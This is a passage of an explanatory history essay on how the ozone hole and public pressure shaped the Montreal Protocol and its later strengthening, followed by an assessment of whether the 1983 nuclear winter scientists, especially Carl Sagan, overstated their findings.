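Scholars disagree about how much scientific consensus the treaty needed. *International Regime Formation*, Rowlands's thesis on ozone and global warming, treats consensus and tolerable economic costs as necessary for such a treaty, and public opinion as a catalyst that can speed up an agreement but is not essential. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann emphasises how incomplete the consensus was when governments signed. Both views are reasonable, because by 1986 most scientists accepted that unlimited growth in CFCs would deplete the ozone layer, but they did not agree on how much or how soon, or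 on what was happening over Antarctica.

Dialogue Earth goes further and argues that public opinion hardly mattered. In an American poll from December 1987 and January 1988, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth of 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water, and fewer than half of respondents expressed serious concern. The article also notes that newspapers in four large countries, including the United States and Britain, printed very few stories about ozone between 1977 and 1985.

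The poll is good evidence that the treaty did not result from overwhelming public demand. It cannot show that publicity had no effect, since officials may respond to a campaign even when most voters are more concerned about tap water. The newspaper count is less helpful because it ends in 1985, the year the hole made the news, and so misses the period when publicity could have influenced the Protocol.

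### American interests and DuPont

The United States pushed for strong controls partly because they seemed well worth the cost. The EPA estimated that the Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and yield benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century. Even if no other country joined, the estimated benefits to the United States were about $1.4 trillion. The economist Scott Barrett and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use these figures to explain American policy. The EPA completed the estimates after the main decisions, but the president's Council of Economic Advisers had done a similar analysis in 1987 and also found that the benefits far exceeded the costs.

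These numbers depend heavily on the value placed on each death and on how people behave several generations ahead, but the benefits could have been a hundred times smaller and still exceeded the costs. An official who had never seen a picture of the hole could have supported the treaty on these grounds.

American officials also faced a legal deadline. The NRDC, which had petitioned against spray cans in 1974, sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to act on its 1980 plans. The settlement required the agency to decide in 1987 whether to regulate. American manufacturers therefore faced possible limits that would not apply to their European competitors. In September 1986 their trade association dropped its opposition to any international limit on CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, supported a worldwide cap.

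A common explanation for DuPont's support is that it expected to profit from selling substitutes. According to Dialogue Earth, it had identified a promising replacement, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Around the time of the Protocol it applied for more than twenty patents on alternatives, and in 1988 the head of its Freon division spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market". The political scientist Karen Litfin compares regulation and substitutes to the chicken and the egg, since there would be no substitutes without regulation, but many people thought regulation depended on the promise of substitutes.

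The profit motive better explains why DuPont could accept limits on CFCs than when it gave them up. The company had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. On 4 March 1988, six months after the signing, its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused a request from three senators to stop production and said that the science did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a large group of scientists led by NASA, reported that CFCs were the main cause of the hole and that ozone had also declined over the populated northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced a complete phase-out. The market for substitutes cannot have changed much in the three weeks after Heckert's refusal, so the new evidence probably explains the timing better.

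### Hats and sunglasses

The American position nearly collapsed in the spring of 1987. Some officials in the Reagan administration thought Benedick's team was conceding too much to environmentalists and tried to have him replaced. On 29 May newspapers reported that one of these critics, Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, had suggested "personal protection" as an alternative to a treaty, meaning that people could wear hats and sunglasses and stay out of the sun.

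Hodel said that the reports were misleading and that the president simply deserved a full range of options, but his explanation came too late to prevent ridicule. Cartoonists drew animals in sunglasses, and environmentalists asked who would put hats on the fish and the corn. In early June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging the president to seek strong controls. Later that month Reagan approved a negotiating position close to the one Benedick's team had been defending.

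This is probably the best evidence that publicity influenced the Protocol. The ridicule came before the decision, and it damaged the people who were trying to change the American position. It worked because most people already understood that less ozone meant more skin cancer, a link that the spray-can campaign had made familiar and the hole had put back in the news. But the president also had the economic analysis, and the State Department and the EPA supported the treaty, so it might well have survived without the ridicule.

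The hole therefore contributed somewhat to the 1987 treaty, though less than in the popular account. Planned talks, an accepted scientific assessment, a court deadline and a favourable balance of costs already pointed towards an agreement. The hole and the press coverage probably made it harder for the administration to back down. Without them, the treaty might have been weaker, or the same treaty might have come a few years later.

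### Why the first treaty was not enough

The Protocol required industrial countries to freeze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from 1989 and to halve them by 1998. The European Community had originally wanted to go no further than a freeze. A simple model shows why a freeze would not have stopped CFCs from building up in the air. It treats the atmosphere as one well-mixed box:

dC/dt = E − C/T

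C is the amount of the gas in the air, E is the amount emitted each year, and T is the gas's average lifetime. Each year the air gains E and loses C/T. The amount holds steady only when the gain equals the loss, or C = E × T.

The 2022 international assessment puts the lifetime of CFC-12, the longer-lived of the two main CFCs, at about 102 years, so about 1 per cent of the CFC-12 in the air was breaking down each year in the mid-1980s. The amount in the air was still growing by about 4 per cent a year, so annual emissions must have been about 5 per cent of that amount, five times the loss.

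Freezing emissions would have kept them at 5 units. The amount in the air would then have gone on rising towards 5 × 102 = 510, more than five times where it started. For any constant level of emissions, the amount after t years is

C(t) = ET + (100 − ET)e^(−t/T)

which gives these results:

| Emissions | After 10 years | After 50 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 138 | 259 | 510 |
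| Cut by half | 114 | 160 | 255 |
| Cut by 80 per cent | 100 | 101 | 102 |
| Stopped | 91 | 61 | 0 |

So just stopping the amount from rising required an immediate cut of about 80 per cent. For CFC-11, which lasts about 52 years, the same calculation gives a cut of roughly two thirds. The model leaves out the delay between making a refrigerator and the escape of its gas, and assumes that a cut takes effect at once. Both simplifications make the 1987 treaty look better than it was.

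A more detailed study by Harry Slaper and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 1996, reached the same conclusion for skin cancer. They estimated that cases would have roughly quadrupled by 2100 with no controls and doubled under the 1987 treaty. Under the tighter rules of 1992, the increase would stay small, peaking at about 10 per cent around 2060.

It was therefore the later agreements that protected the ozone layer, and evidence that humans had caused the hole played a much larger role in them. Benedick dates the proof to March 1988 and says that governments then moved quickly to strengthen the treaty. In London in June 1990, they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries switch. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to the start of 1996. The number of controlled substances grew from eight to more than ninety.

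Publicity also had more effect in Europe during this period. In Britain, Friends of the Earth threatened a boycott of CFC sprays in 1988, and the main manufacturers soon promised to stop using the gases. Margaret Thatcher's government, which had opposed strong controls, went on to host the London meeting. By then campaigners, scientists and the chemical company ICI, which was developing its own substitutes, were all pressing for cuts, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

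### The sceptics and the exaggerations

Opposition continued after the treaty. Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist who had worked on weather satellites, argued that natural changes might explain the ozone losses and that the danger to health was small. Singer said a 5 per cent loss would expose people to about as much extra ultraviolet light as moving sixty miles towards the equator.

The comparison is roughly right for one person, but it does not measure the total harm. A risk that hardly matters to an individual can still cause many thousands of cancers in a large population. The same answer applies to a similar point William Kellogg had made about the supersonic airliner. The comparison also covers only the ozone loss at the time, whereas the treaty was meant to prevent a much larger one. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing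 by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, two thirds of the world's ozone had gone by 2065.

Singer had better grounds for doubting the link between ozone loss and existing cancers. Skin cancer had been rising for decades before the hole appeared, largely because people were spending more time in the sun. Eight American measuring stations had recorded a slight fall in ultraviolet light between 1974 and 1985. Local air pollution and imperfect instruments may explain the fall, but it meant nobody could point to an observed increase over American cities.

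Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist and former governor of Washington state, revived the argument that volcanoes produced most of the chlorine. In *Trashing the Planet* (1990), she wrote that the eruption of Mount Augustine in Alaska in 1976 had released 570 times as much chlorine as a year's world production of CFCs. The figure came from a paper in *Science*, where it was an estimate for a gigantic eruption in California about 700,000 years ago.

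Even when a volcano emits a lot of chlorine, rain removes most of it before it can reach the stratosphere. CFCs reach the stratosphere because they do not dissolve in water. They also contain fluorine, which has almost no natural source in the stratosphere and so serves as a chemical marker for them. During the 1990s, measurements from a NASA satellite showed hydrogen fluoride and hydrogen chloride increasing there in the proportions expected from CFCs and related industrial gases.

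In September 1995 Singer told a congressional hearing that scientists had reached no consensus on ozone depletion. Three weeks later Molina, Rowland and Paul Crutzen won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for explaining it. Republican bills to delay or repeal the American phase-out failed.

The sceptics were right, however, that some warnings were exaggerated. Benedick writes that supporters of strong action "generally did not sensationalize their conclusions". That is fair to most of the scientists who advised the negotiators, but not to everyone who wrote about ozone. The 1975 magazine article that predicted doomsday by 2000 was one exception. In the early 1990s, reporters described sheep going blind under the hole in southern Chile. A medical team from Johns Hopkins University investigated and found that the animals had an ordinary eye infection.

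A warning in 1992 had more serious consequences. On 3 February NASA announced that its aircraft had found record levels of chlorine monoxide over New England and eastern Canada, and said that a northern ozone hole might form if the cold weather lasted. *Time* put the vanishing ozone on its cover, and Senator Al Gore talked about a hole over Kennebunkport, Maine, where President Bush had his holiday home. Within days the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out, and Bush brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995. The Arctic stratosphere then warmed, and no hole appeared.

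NASA's measurements were correct and its forecast was conditional, but much of the coverage left out the condition. In this case, alarm came immediately before a policy change and very probably hastened it. The faster phase-out was still a good decision, because CFCs were depleting ozone whether or not a northern hole opened that spring. But the scientists lost credibility, and sceptics cited the hole that never appeared for years afterwards.

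### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The treaty has nearly eliminated production of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. In November 2026, its Ozone Secretariat put the phase-out at 99.5 per cent, and governments agreed on $695 million for the fund created in London, to cover 2027 to 2029. Levels in the atmosphere are falling much more slowly because the gases last so long. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, measured relative to the period before the hole.

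The hole still forms every year, and its size depends heavily on the weather. In 2025 it was among the weakest since 1992. WMO (2026) calculates that 36.7 million tons of ozone were missing at its worst point, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was much larger. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, reports that it covered an average of 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October, the seventh-largest area in 48 years of monitoring. An unusually strong polar vortex kept a larger area cold enough for ozone destruction. Newman estimates that the hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

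With such large swings, a single good or bad year is weak evidence about the treaty. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) used a better test in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*. They compared changes in ozone at different heights and in different months with the pattern that falling levels of CFCs and similar gases should produce. The match was close enough for them to attribute the recovery to the decline in those gases with high confidence.

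The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The executive summary of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026. After the large hole of 2026, NOAA still expected ozone to recover later this century.

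One exemption in the treaty may slow the ozone layer's recovery. Factories can still use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that emissions from this use are holding back the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and the effects of burning space debris could together delay it by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

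## What did the nuclear winter scientists claim, and did they exaggerate?

The five scientists who published the nuclear winter forecast in 1983 had good reason to say that smoke could turn a nuclear war into a worldwide disaster, but they probably overestimated how cold it would get. Carl Sagan, the astronomer who became their public voice, also presented the result as more settled than it was. Scientists largely settled the argument about the ozone hole by flying aircraft into it, but the only complete test of nuclear winter would be a nuclear war. The forecast therefore depends on a chain of calculations about fires, smoke and weather, and modest changes in the early steps greatly change the result.

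### From warheads to cold

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks were reviewing what a nuclear war would do to ozone and air quality when they realised that burning forests, cities and oil would also produce enormous amounts of smoke. They estimated the smoke from forests but did not calculate how far temperatures would fall. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, who were already studying the effects of nuclear war on the atmosphere, took up the idea and added smoke to their work, according to *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War* (1985), a review by scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons design laboratory in California.

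Sagan, Pollack and Toon had become interested in dust after the spacecraft Mariner 9 reached Mars in 1971, during a dust storm that covered the whole planet. The dusty air was warm, and the ground beneath it was much colder than usual. Their calculations of this effect also gave about the right cooling for large volcanic eruptions on Earth, generally a fraction of a degree. For smoke from burning cities, they calculated far greater cooling.

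The TTAPS calculation starts with a war. In the baseline case, the United States and the Soviet Union set off 10,400 explosions with a total yield of 5,000 megatons, well under half of what they owned. A fifth of that yield falls on cities and industry. The next steps give the fuel burned and the smoke produced:

smoke = area burned × fuel burned per square metre × fraction that rises as smoke

Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (*Foreign Affairs*), gives figures for the smoke from burning cities. In the centres, 12,000 square kilometres burn, with 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and 1.1 per cent of the fuel becomes smoke, about 13 million tonnes. In the suburbs, 230,000 square kilometres burn, with 15 kilograms per square metre, and 3.6 per cent becomes smoke, about 124 million tonnes. Forest fires and other sources bring the total to 225 million tonnes. The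 area burned, the fuel per square metre and the fraction that becomes smoke are all estimates. Because they are multiplied together, the smoke estimate for cities would be eight times too high if each were twice its true value.

TTAPS assumed that about 5 per cent of the smoke would reach the stratosphere and that the rest would stay lower, where rain could wash it out.

The amount of sunlight that gets through depends on the smoke's optical depth, τ, a measure of how opaque it is:

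fraction of light transmitted = exp(−τ)

At Livermore, Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues (1983) calculated in *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange* that half a gram of smoke above each square metre of ground could block more than 90 per cent of visible light. Since exp(−2.3) is 0.1, half a gram corresponds to an optical depth of about 2.3, and a whole gram to about 4.6. If 225 million tonnes of smoke spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere's 255 trillion square metres, there would be 0.88 grams above each square metre. The optical depth would then be 0.88 × 4.6, or about 4.1, and less than 2 per cent of the light would reach the ground, since exp(−4.1) is 0.017.

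| Smoke (million tonnes) | Optical depth | Light reaching the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 70% |
| 50 | 0.9 | 41% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 16% |
| 225 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 5.4 | 0.4% |

This example ignores rain, which would remove some of the smoke, and clumping, which would make the particles block less light. It also assumes that the smoke is spread evenly, when it would begin as thick patches over the burning countries. If all 225 million tonnes covered only half of the hemisphere, that half would be almost black and the other half would have normal daylight, so average daylight would be about 50 per cent of normal instead of 2 per cent.

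The formula also doesn't give the temperature, which depends on how high the smoke is. Smoke near the ground warms the air there, which keeps the surface fairly warm. Smoke above most of the atmosphere's water vapour loses its heat to space more easily, so the ground cools.

TTAPS calculated the cooling with a one-dimensional model, which follows a single column of air. It has no winds to bring warmth from the oceans, no seasons, and no difference between day and night. *Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983) found that many simulated wars of several thousand megatons could reduce daylight to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C. In the baseline case, land reached about −20°C after a month and stayed colder than normal for 300 days, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from the Johns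 Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. That was a drop of about 35°C from the model's starting temperature of about 13°C, the hemisphere's annual average.

Leaving out the oceans made the result too cold, but another simplification had the opposite effect. In the model, rain kept washing out smoke at roughly the normal rate, but hot, smoky air above cold ground would suppress rain, so the smoke might last much longer.

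### A weapons laboratory checks the numbers

A draft of the TTAPS paper was circulating among specialists by the spring of 1983. Livermore scientists read it and did their own study, finishing on 15 August, ten weeks before the public heard of nuclear winter. The laboratory marked the report internal and barred anyone from citing it outside the laboratory. It became widely available only after the National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington, obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act, as Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) describes.

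Tarter's team assumed a war of 5,300 megatons and 208 million tonnes of smoke, and described its results as in "qualitative accord" with TTAPS. Light in the Northern Hemisphere could fall by 90 per cent or more, and the middle of a continent might cool by as much as 30°C. But a two-dimensional model, which included differences in latitude, gave an average cooling over land of 5 to 10°C, less than a third of the TTAPS figure.

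The team also doubted the assumptions about the fires. Cities might hold only half as much fuel as TTAPS assumed, and the fraction turning into smoke might be as little as a tenth. The team thought firestorms were unlikely to carry much smoke into the stratosphere, and it roughly halved the estimate of smoke from forests. But more of the fuel might burn, and the smoke might stay up longer. Overall, Tarter and colleagues judged that the estimate of total smoke could be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

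A weapons laboratory had no obvious reason to help the case for disarmament, especially in a report it did not intend to publish. Its broad agreement with TTAPS is therefore good evidence that TTAPS did not invent the danger. It is weaker evidence that TTAPS had the right amount of smoke, because Tarter's team started from the TTAPS fire estimates and adjusted them. The 1985 Livermore review likewise called the agreement among the other studies that had appeared by then "somewhat deceptive", because they had borrowed most of their assumptions about smoke from Crutzen and Birks and from TTAPS.

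### A launch in a Sunday magazine

On 30 October 1983, more than 10 million American households received the Sunday newspaper magazine *Parade*, with a cover about whether nuclear war would be the end of the world. In *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) told readers that a 5,000-megaton war would bring darkness and temperatures of −25°C, that most of the survivors would starve, and that human extinction was a real possibility. Sagan was by then probably the best-known scientist in America because of the television series *Cosmos*.

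A two-day conference in Washington opened the next morning, with Soviet scientists joining by satellite. The organisers had professional help with publicity. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) quotes a publicist named Porter as saying the timing was lucky because reporters had come back from the American invasion of Grenada with little to write about.

Three weeks later, on 20 November, about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. The film did not show a nuclear winter. In the studio discussion that followed, Sagan told Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara and the other guests that a real nuclear war could be much worse. He compared the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash with petrol, one holding nine thousand matches and the other seven thousand, each worried about who was ahead.

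*Science* published the TTAPS paper on 23 December, together with a paper by twenty scientists, mostly biologists, on how the cold and dark would affect living things. Sagan's *Foreign Affairs* article, aimed at people who made or debated nuclear policy, appeared that winter. In it, he argued that a nuclear winter would become possible above a threshold of roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads and called for cutting the world's arsenals by more than 90 per cent.

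### Did the publicity come too soon?

Critics complained that the public heard the conclusion nearly eight weeks before scientists could read the paper. The CFC paper had been published about three months before the press conference.

The criticism is only partly fair, because the work had received more scrutiny than most papers get before publication. Almost a hundred scientists had reviewed the results at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983, and the Livermore study shows that specialists outside the group had the draft and were criticizing it in detail.

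But the scrutiny was private, and readers of *Parade* heard only that more than 100 scientists had examined the results and that any remaining arguments were on "points of detail". Tarter's team considered a possible tenfold error in the smoke more than a detail. It expected the groups to present their findings together at a meeting of the American Geophysical Union in December. If Sagan had waited until then, reporters might have heard Livermore's figure of 5 to 10°C alongside the TTAPS result.

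Sagan also told readers of *Foreign Affairs* that a National Academy of Sciences panel had come to similar conclusions. The Academy did not announce its report until December 1984. In it, the Academy confirmed that a nuclear winter was possible but estimated the smoke at anywhere from 20 to 650 million tonnes. By the formula above, the lower amount would let through 70 per cent of the sunlight and the higher amount almost none.

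### Did they choose the worst case?

TTAPS modelled several dozen wars, from 100 to 25,000 megatons, so the charge that it considered only the worst case is wrong. One case, a 3,000-megaton attack on missile silos, assumed no fires. The paper labelled its more pessimistic cases "severe" and did not use them as the baseline. The Academy later assumed a slightly larger war than the TTAPS baseline, and Livermore assumed one of about the same size.

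But Sagan's popular accounts leaned towards the more frightening estimates. The −25°C in *Parade* was the coldest figure in the paper's range. In *Foreign Affairs* he mentioned early estimates that winds would reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent, then left the correction out "to provide a small margin of safety". He was open about this, and he also left out effects that might have prolonged the cold. But a safety margin suits engineering better than forecasting, because readers who remembered only the main figures would have taken the cautious estimate for the likely one.

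The claim about the 100-megaton war is harder to defend. Sagan told *Parade* readers that a war using less than 1 per cent of the world's arsenals, and only against cities, would bring cold and dark "almost as severe" as the 5,000-megaton case. TTAPS assumed that in this war 3.3 per cent of the burned material in city centres became smoke, three times the baseline fraction. Even at that rate, producing 100 million tonnes of smoke would require burning about 30,000 square kilometres of dense city centre, or 300 in each of the 100 cities. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, part of an international scientific review, cites an estimate in which an equally dense district covered 47 to 100 square kilometres. At the baseline fraction, burning the same 30,000 square kilometres would produce 33 million tonnes of smoke, and more than half of the sunlight would get through.

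The wording also became slightly stronger as the claims reached the public. The summary of the TTAPS paper calls the results "necessarily imprecise" and suggests that the threshold "may be very low", but in *Parade* it "is very low". The biologists wrote that human extinction "cannot be excluded", whereas Sagan wrote of "a real possibility".

### The threshold

Sagan had a political reason to want a threshold, a number of warheads that could ruin the climate, because governments would then know how far they had to disarm. He first put it at a few hundred explosions over cities, or 2,000 to 3,000 powerful explosions on the ground at places such as missile silos. He then combined these into a single range of 500 to 2,000 warheads. He marked this range as a band on a graph of the superpowers' arsenals and called the area above it the "Doomsday Zone". According to the graph, the United States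 had crossed the threshold around 1953 and the Soviet Union around 1966, and deep cuts could bring the world back below it by 2000.

He wrote that the range was only "very roughly" right, and he noted under the graph that the band's edges were more uncertain than they looked. But it is hard to take these caveats seriously when he also gave the year in which each country crossed the line.

The climatic effect of a nuclear war depends on its smoke, and the number of warheads is a poor guide to how much it would produce. In Sagan's table, 2,250 explosions at missile silos produce no smoke, while 1,000 smaller ones set a hundred cities on fire. Sagan knew this and gave a separate threshold of about 100 million tonnes of smoke.

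Even that figure is not a sharp boundary. The 1985 Livermore review predicted mainly regional cooling below about 50 million tonnes of smoke and severe effects over much of the world above about 300 million. In between, the outcome depended on the season, the height of the smoke and many other factors. The table above shows a similar pattern, with light fading quickly as smoke increases but no sudden cutoff. Sagan was right that a nuclear war that targeted cities could be disastrous with far fewer weapons than the superpowers owned, but the model did not support a specific number that negotiators could use as a target.

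### A spokesman with a cause

Sagan openly wanted fewer nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s he told colleagues planning a space probe that he would do little work on it because he was busy "saving the world from nuclear holocaust", according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. The article also reports that he was not a major contributor to the science in the TTAPS paper. The group needed his fame for protection. Toon, Ackerman and Pollack worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director was afraid of angering the Reagan administration. Pollack telephoned Sagan, who persuaded the director to drop his objections.

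Sagan's fame also made him an easy target for critics. The conservative columnist William F. Buckley called him "so arrogant he might have been confused with, well, me", and others suspected that the whole idea served Soviet propaganda. These criticisms have no bearing on how much smoke a burning city makes. But Sagan's politics were a fair reason to check his choice of numbers, and the 100-megaton case should have been checked more closely than it was.

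Edward Teller, the most prominent scientific critic, also had a cause. He had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb and founded the Livermore laboratory, and he was promoting a missile defence system, the Strategic Defense Initiative. The system would be much less valuable if even the few warheads that got past it could cause a climatic disaster. In *Nature* in 1984 Teller stressed the uncertainties, but even with help from Livermore staff he conceded that nuclear winter "has not been excluded". Although Teller and Sagan sounded like complete opposites in public, both accepted in print that a nuclear winter was possible, and they disagreed about how likely it was and what governments should do about it.

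Russell Seitz, a visiting scholar at Harvard, went further in 1986. In *The National Interest* and *The Wall Street Journal*, he compared the Earth in the TTAPS model to a dry, featureless billiard ball, accused the TTAPS scientists of putting politics before science, and declared the theory finished. The comparison was fair for a one-dimensional model, and the Livermore scientists had made the same criticism more politely. But by then other researchers had used models with oceans, winds and seasons, and these still showed serious cooling.

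### From winter to autumn

The most damaging criticism came from scientists who had at first supported TTAPS. *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* (Covey, Schneider and Thompson, 1984) used an early three-dimensional model and found that temperatures in the interiors of continents could fall well below freezing within days at any time of year. Two years later Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, published *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* in *Foreign Affairs*. Their improved model allowed for rain washing out the smoke and for smoke trapping some of the ground's heat. In this model, a summer war cooled the northern mid-latitudes by an average of roughly 10 to 15°C, and a winter war by much less. Journalists called this a "nuclear autumn".

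On a farm in the middle of a continent where the normal July temperature is 25°C, a drop of 35°C would bring it to −10°C, while a drop of 12°C would bring it to 13°C, like a cool day in October. With the smaller drop, there might still be brief frosts, but the ground would not stay frozen for months.

Thompson and Schneider also rejected the two conclusions that had given nuclear winter most of its political force. They thought human extinction was extremely unlikely and that there was no clear threshold for severe effects. But the word "autumn" could make the danger sound too mild. Sagan had cited an estimate that a drop of 12 to 15°C would by itself wipe out American wheat and maize, and Thompson and Schneider thought more people might die from lost harvests and the collapse of trade than from the explosions.

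The amount of smoke was still the largest uncertainty. Joyce Penner, who had worked on Livermore's 1983 study, reviewed the published estimates for *Nature* and found that they varied so widely that one could use them to predict either minor or massive effects on the climate (Penner 1986, *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies*). By the end of 1986, researchers were flying aircraft through the smoke of a large fire to measure how much there was and how well it blocked the sun (Science Musings 1986).

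The TTAPS team eventually lowered its own estimate. In *Climate and Smoke*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1990) reviewed the newer work and accepted much of it. Scouras and colleagues put the average cooling of land in the models of the early 1990s at 10 to 20°C, about half the 1983 figure or less. This was closer to Thompson and Schneider's estimate than to the one in *Parade*, although the TTAPS team still called it nuclear winter.

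### The Kuwait oil fires

In January 1991, as American-led forces were driving Iraq out of Kuwait, Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells might weaken the Asian monsoon and damage harvests if it rose high enough. He compared the possible effects to those of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which had led to a "year without a summer". He debated the ozone sceptic Fred Singer on ABC's *Nightline*, where Singer expected the smoke to stay low and wash out within days.

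Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. Under the smoke, it was dark at noon and temperatures fell by several degrees, but Asia's monsoon and harvests did not fail. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew through the smoke that spring and reported in *Science* that it was less abundant and less black than expected, and that it did not rise very high or last very long. Singer was closer to the truth than Sagan, who later listed the forecast among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

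The failure did more harm to Sagan's reputation than to the theory. Hobbs and Radke measured about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. At that rate, the fires would have produced 1.2 million tonnes in a year, compared with 225 million tonnes of smoke in the TTAPS baseline, most of it released within days. Fires at wells scattered across a desert also do not merge into a firestorm, which could carry smoke much higher. Still, Sagan had expected sunlight to heat the smoke and lift it, and this hardly happened in Kuwait.

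Later fires gave the idea more support. Smoke from forest fires in British Columbia in 2017 climbed to about 23 kilometres over the following weeks as the sun warmed it, and smoke from Australian fires in the summer of 2019–20 reached about 35 kilometres. These fires showed that sunlight can lift smoke further once a strong fire has carried it high enough, but scientists do not know how much of the smoke from a burning city would reach that height.

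### What researchers think now

Research nearly stopped after the early 1990s and revived in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan. They assumed a hundred explosions, each about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, which would send about 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In their simulations, average global temperatures fell by 1.25°C for several years, and rainfall fell by 10 per cent.

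That much soot, spread around the world, would block only a few per cent of the sunlight, but in the stratosphere it would do so for years. So in the model, a hundred weapons, far fewer than the 500 at the bottom of Sagan's range, could damage harvests worldwide without causing anything like an Arctic winter.

The same researchers also returned to a war between the United States and Russia. In their model, 150 million tonnes of soot cooled the planet by an average of 7 to 8°C, and it was still 4°C colder than normal after ten years. These averages include the oceans, so the land would have cooled more. If the newer models are right, TTAPS exaggerated how cold it would get but underestimated how long the cold would last.

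Nuclear winter depends on whether the soot gets that high. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the other main American weapons design laboratory, modelled the fires in an India–Pakistan war directly, instead of assuming a height for the soot. In their model, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove, and there was no nuclear winter. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that Los Alamos had modelled a fire with too little fuel, unlike the mass fires that would follow an attack on a crowded city. Livermore then ran its own simulations. Scouras and colleagues report that the smoke in these simulations rose higher and cooled the climate more than in the Los Alamos study, though the effect faded sooner than Robock and Toon's group had found.

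Los Alamos used the same climate model as one of the earlier studies but got a different result because it put the smoke at a different height, so the disagreement is not mainly about climate models. Researchers need to know how much material would burn in a city such as Karachi or Delhi, and whether the fires would merge into a firestorm.

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review requested by Congress, gives no new estimate of the cooling because the committee did no modelling of its own. It found that uncertainty accumulates with each step from nuclear war to its environmental effects, and that the uncertainties about fires and their smoke were among the largest. It also criticised many earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than the world now has, and some for assuming that countries would use their whole arsenals,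 when about half is more likely. The largest of the committee's own scenarios has 2,000 warheads.

The committee recommended that several groups run their models on the same assumptions, as climate scientists routinely do for global warming. This would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the assumptions about fires. The United Nations has set up a panel of 21 scientists on the effects of nuclear war, and the panel is due to report in 2027.

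### Wrong, or too sure?

In 1983 most official studies of nuclear war ignored smoke. TTAPS showed that smoke might matter more than radioactive fallout or damage to the ozone layer for people far from the fighting, and no one has since refuted this basic claim. The Los Alamos result is evidence against a severe effect from a regional war, but it does not rule one out for a war between the largest nuclear powers.

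Several specific claims were probably wrong. Later models did not support the claim that the average land temperature would fall to −20°C, or that a 100-megaton war would be almost as bad as a 5,000-megaton one. Such corrections are normal for a first calculation with a simple model, and the scientists made some of them themselves.

The confidence is harder to excuse, because much of the evidence against it already existed in 1983. Sagan knew that the model left out winds and oceans, and he had an estimate of how much difference they might make. He also knew that it depended on poorly measured properties of fires. In *Parade* he admitted that the effects might be more modest than the group had calculated, but he added that, judging by past experience, more bad surprises were likely, and he described the overall conclusion as agreed. A more accurate warning, nearly as alarming and much harder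 to attack, would have been that a large nuclear war might well cause a climatic disaster, that nobody could yet say how severe it would be, and that the risk was serious enough to influence policy anyway.

### What the dispute cost

The controversy at first brought in research money from the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation in the 1980s. Scouras and colleagues count eleven comprehensive studies by more than 25 researchers in the eight years after TTAPS. But publications fell to one or two a year by 1987, and there were essentially none between 1994 and 2006.

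Scouras and colleagues mainly blame the end of the Cold War, along with impractical policy proposals, the mixing of science with politics, and uncertainties that were hard to reduce. But the Cold War was still going on in 1987, so its end cannot explain the first part of the decline. The bitter argument may have put some people off, but new subjects also normally lose researchers once they have done the easier calculations. When the work resumed, much of the money came from private foundations, disarmament groups and the Swiss foreign ministry, which made it easier for critics to describe the research as advocacy.

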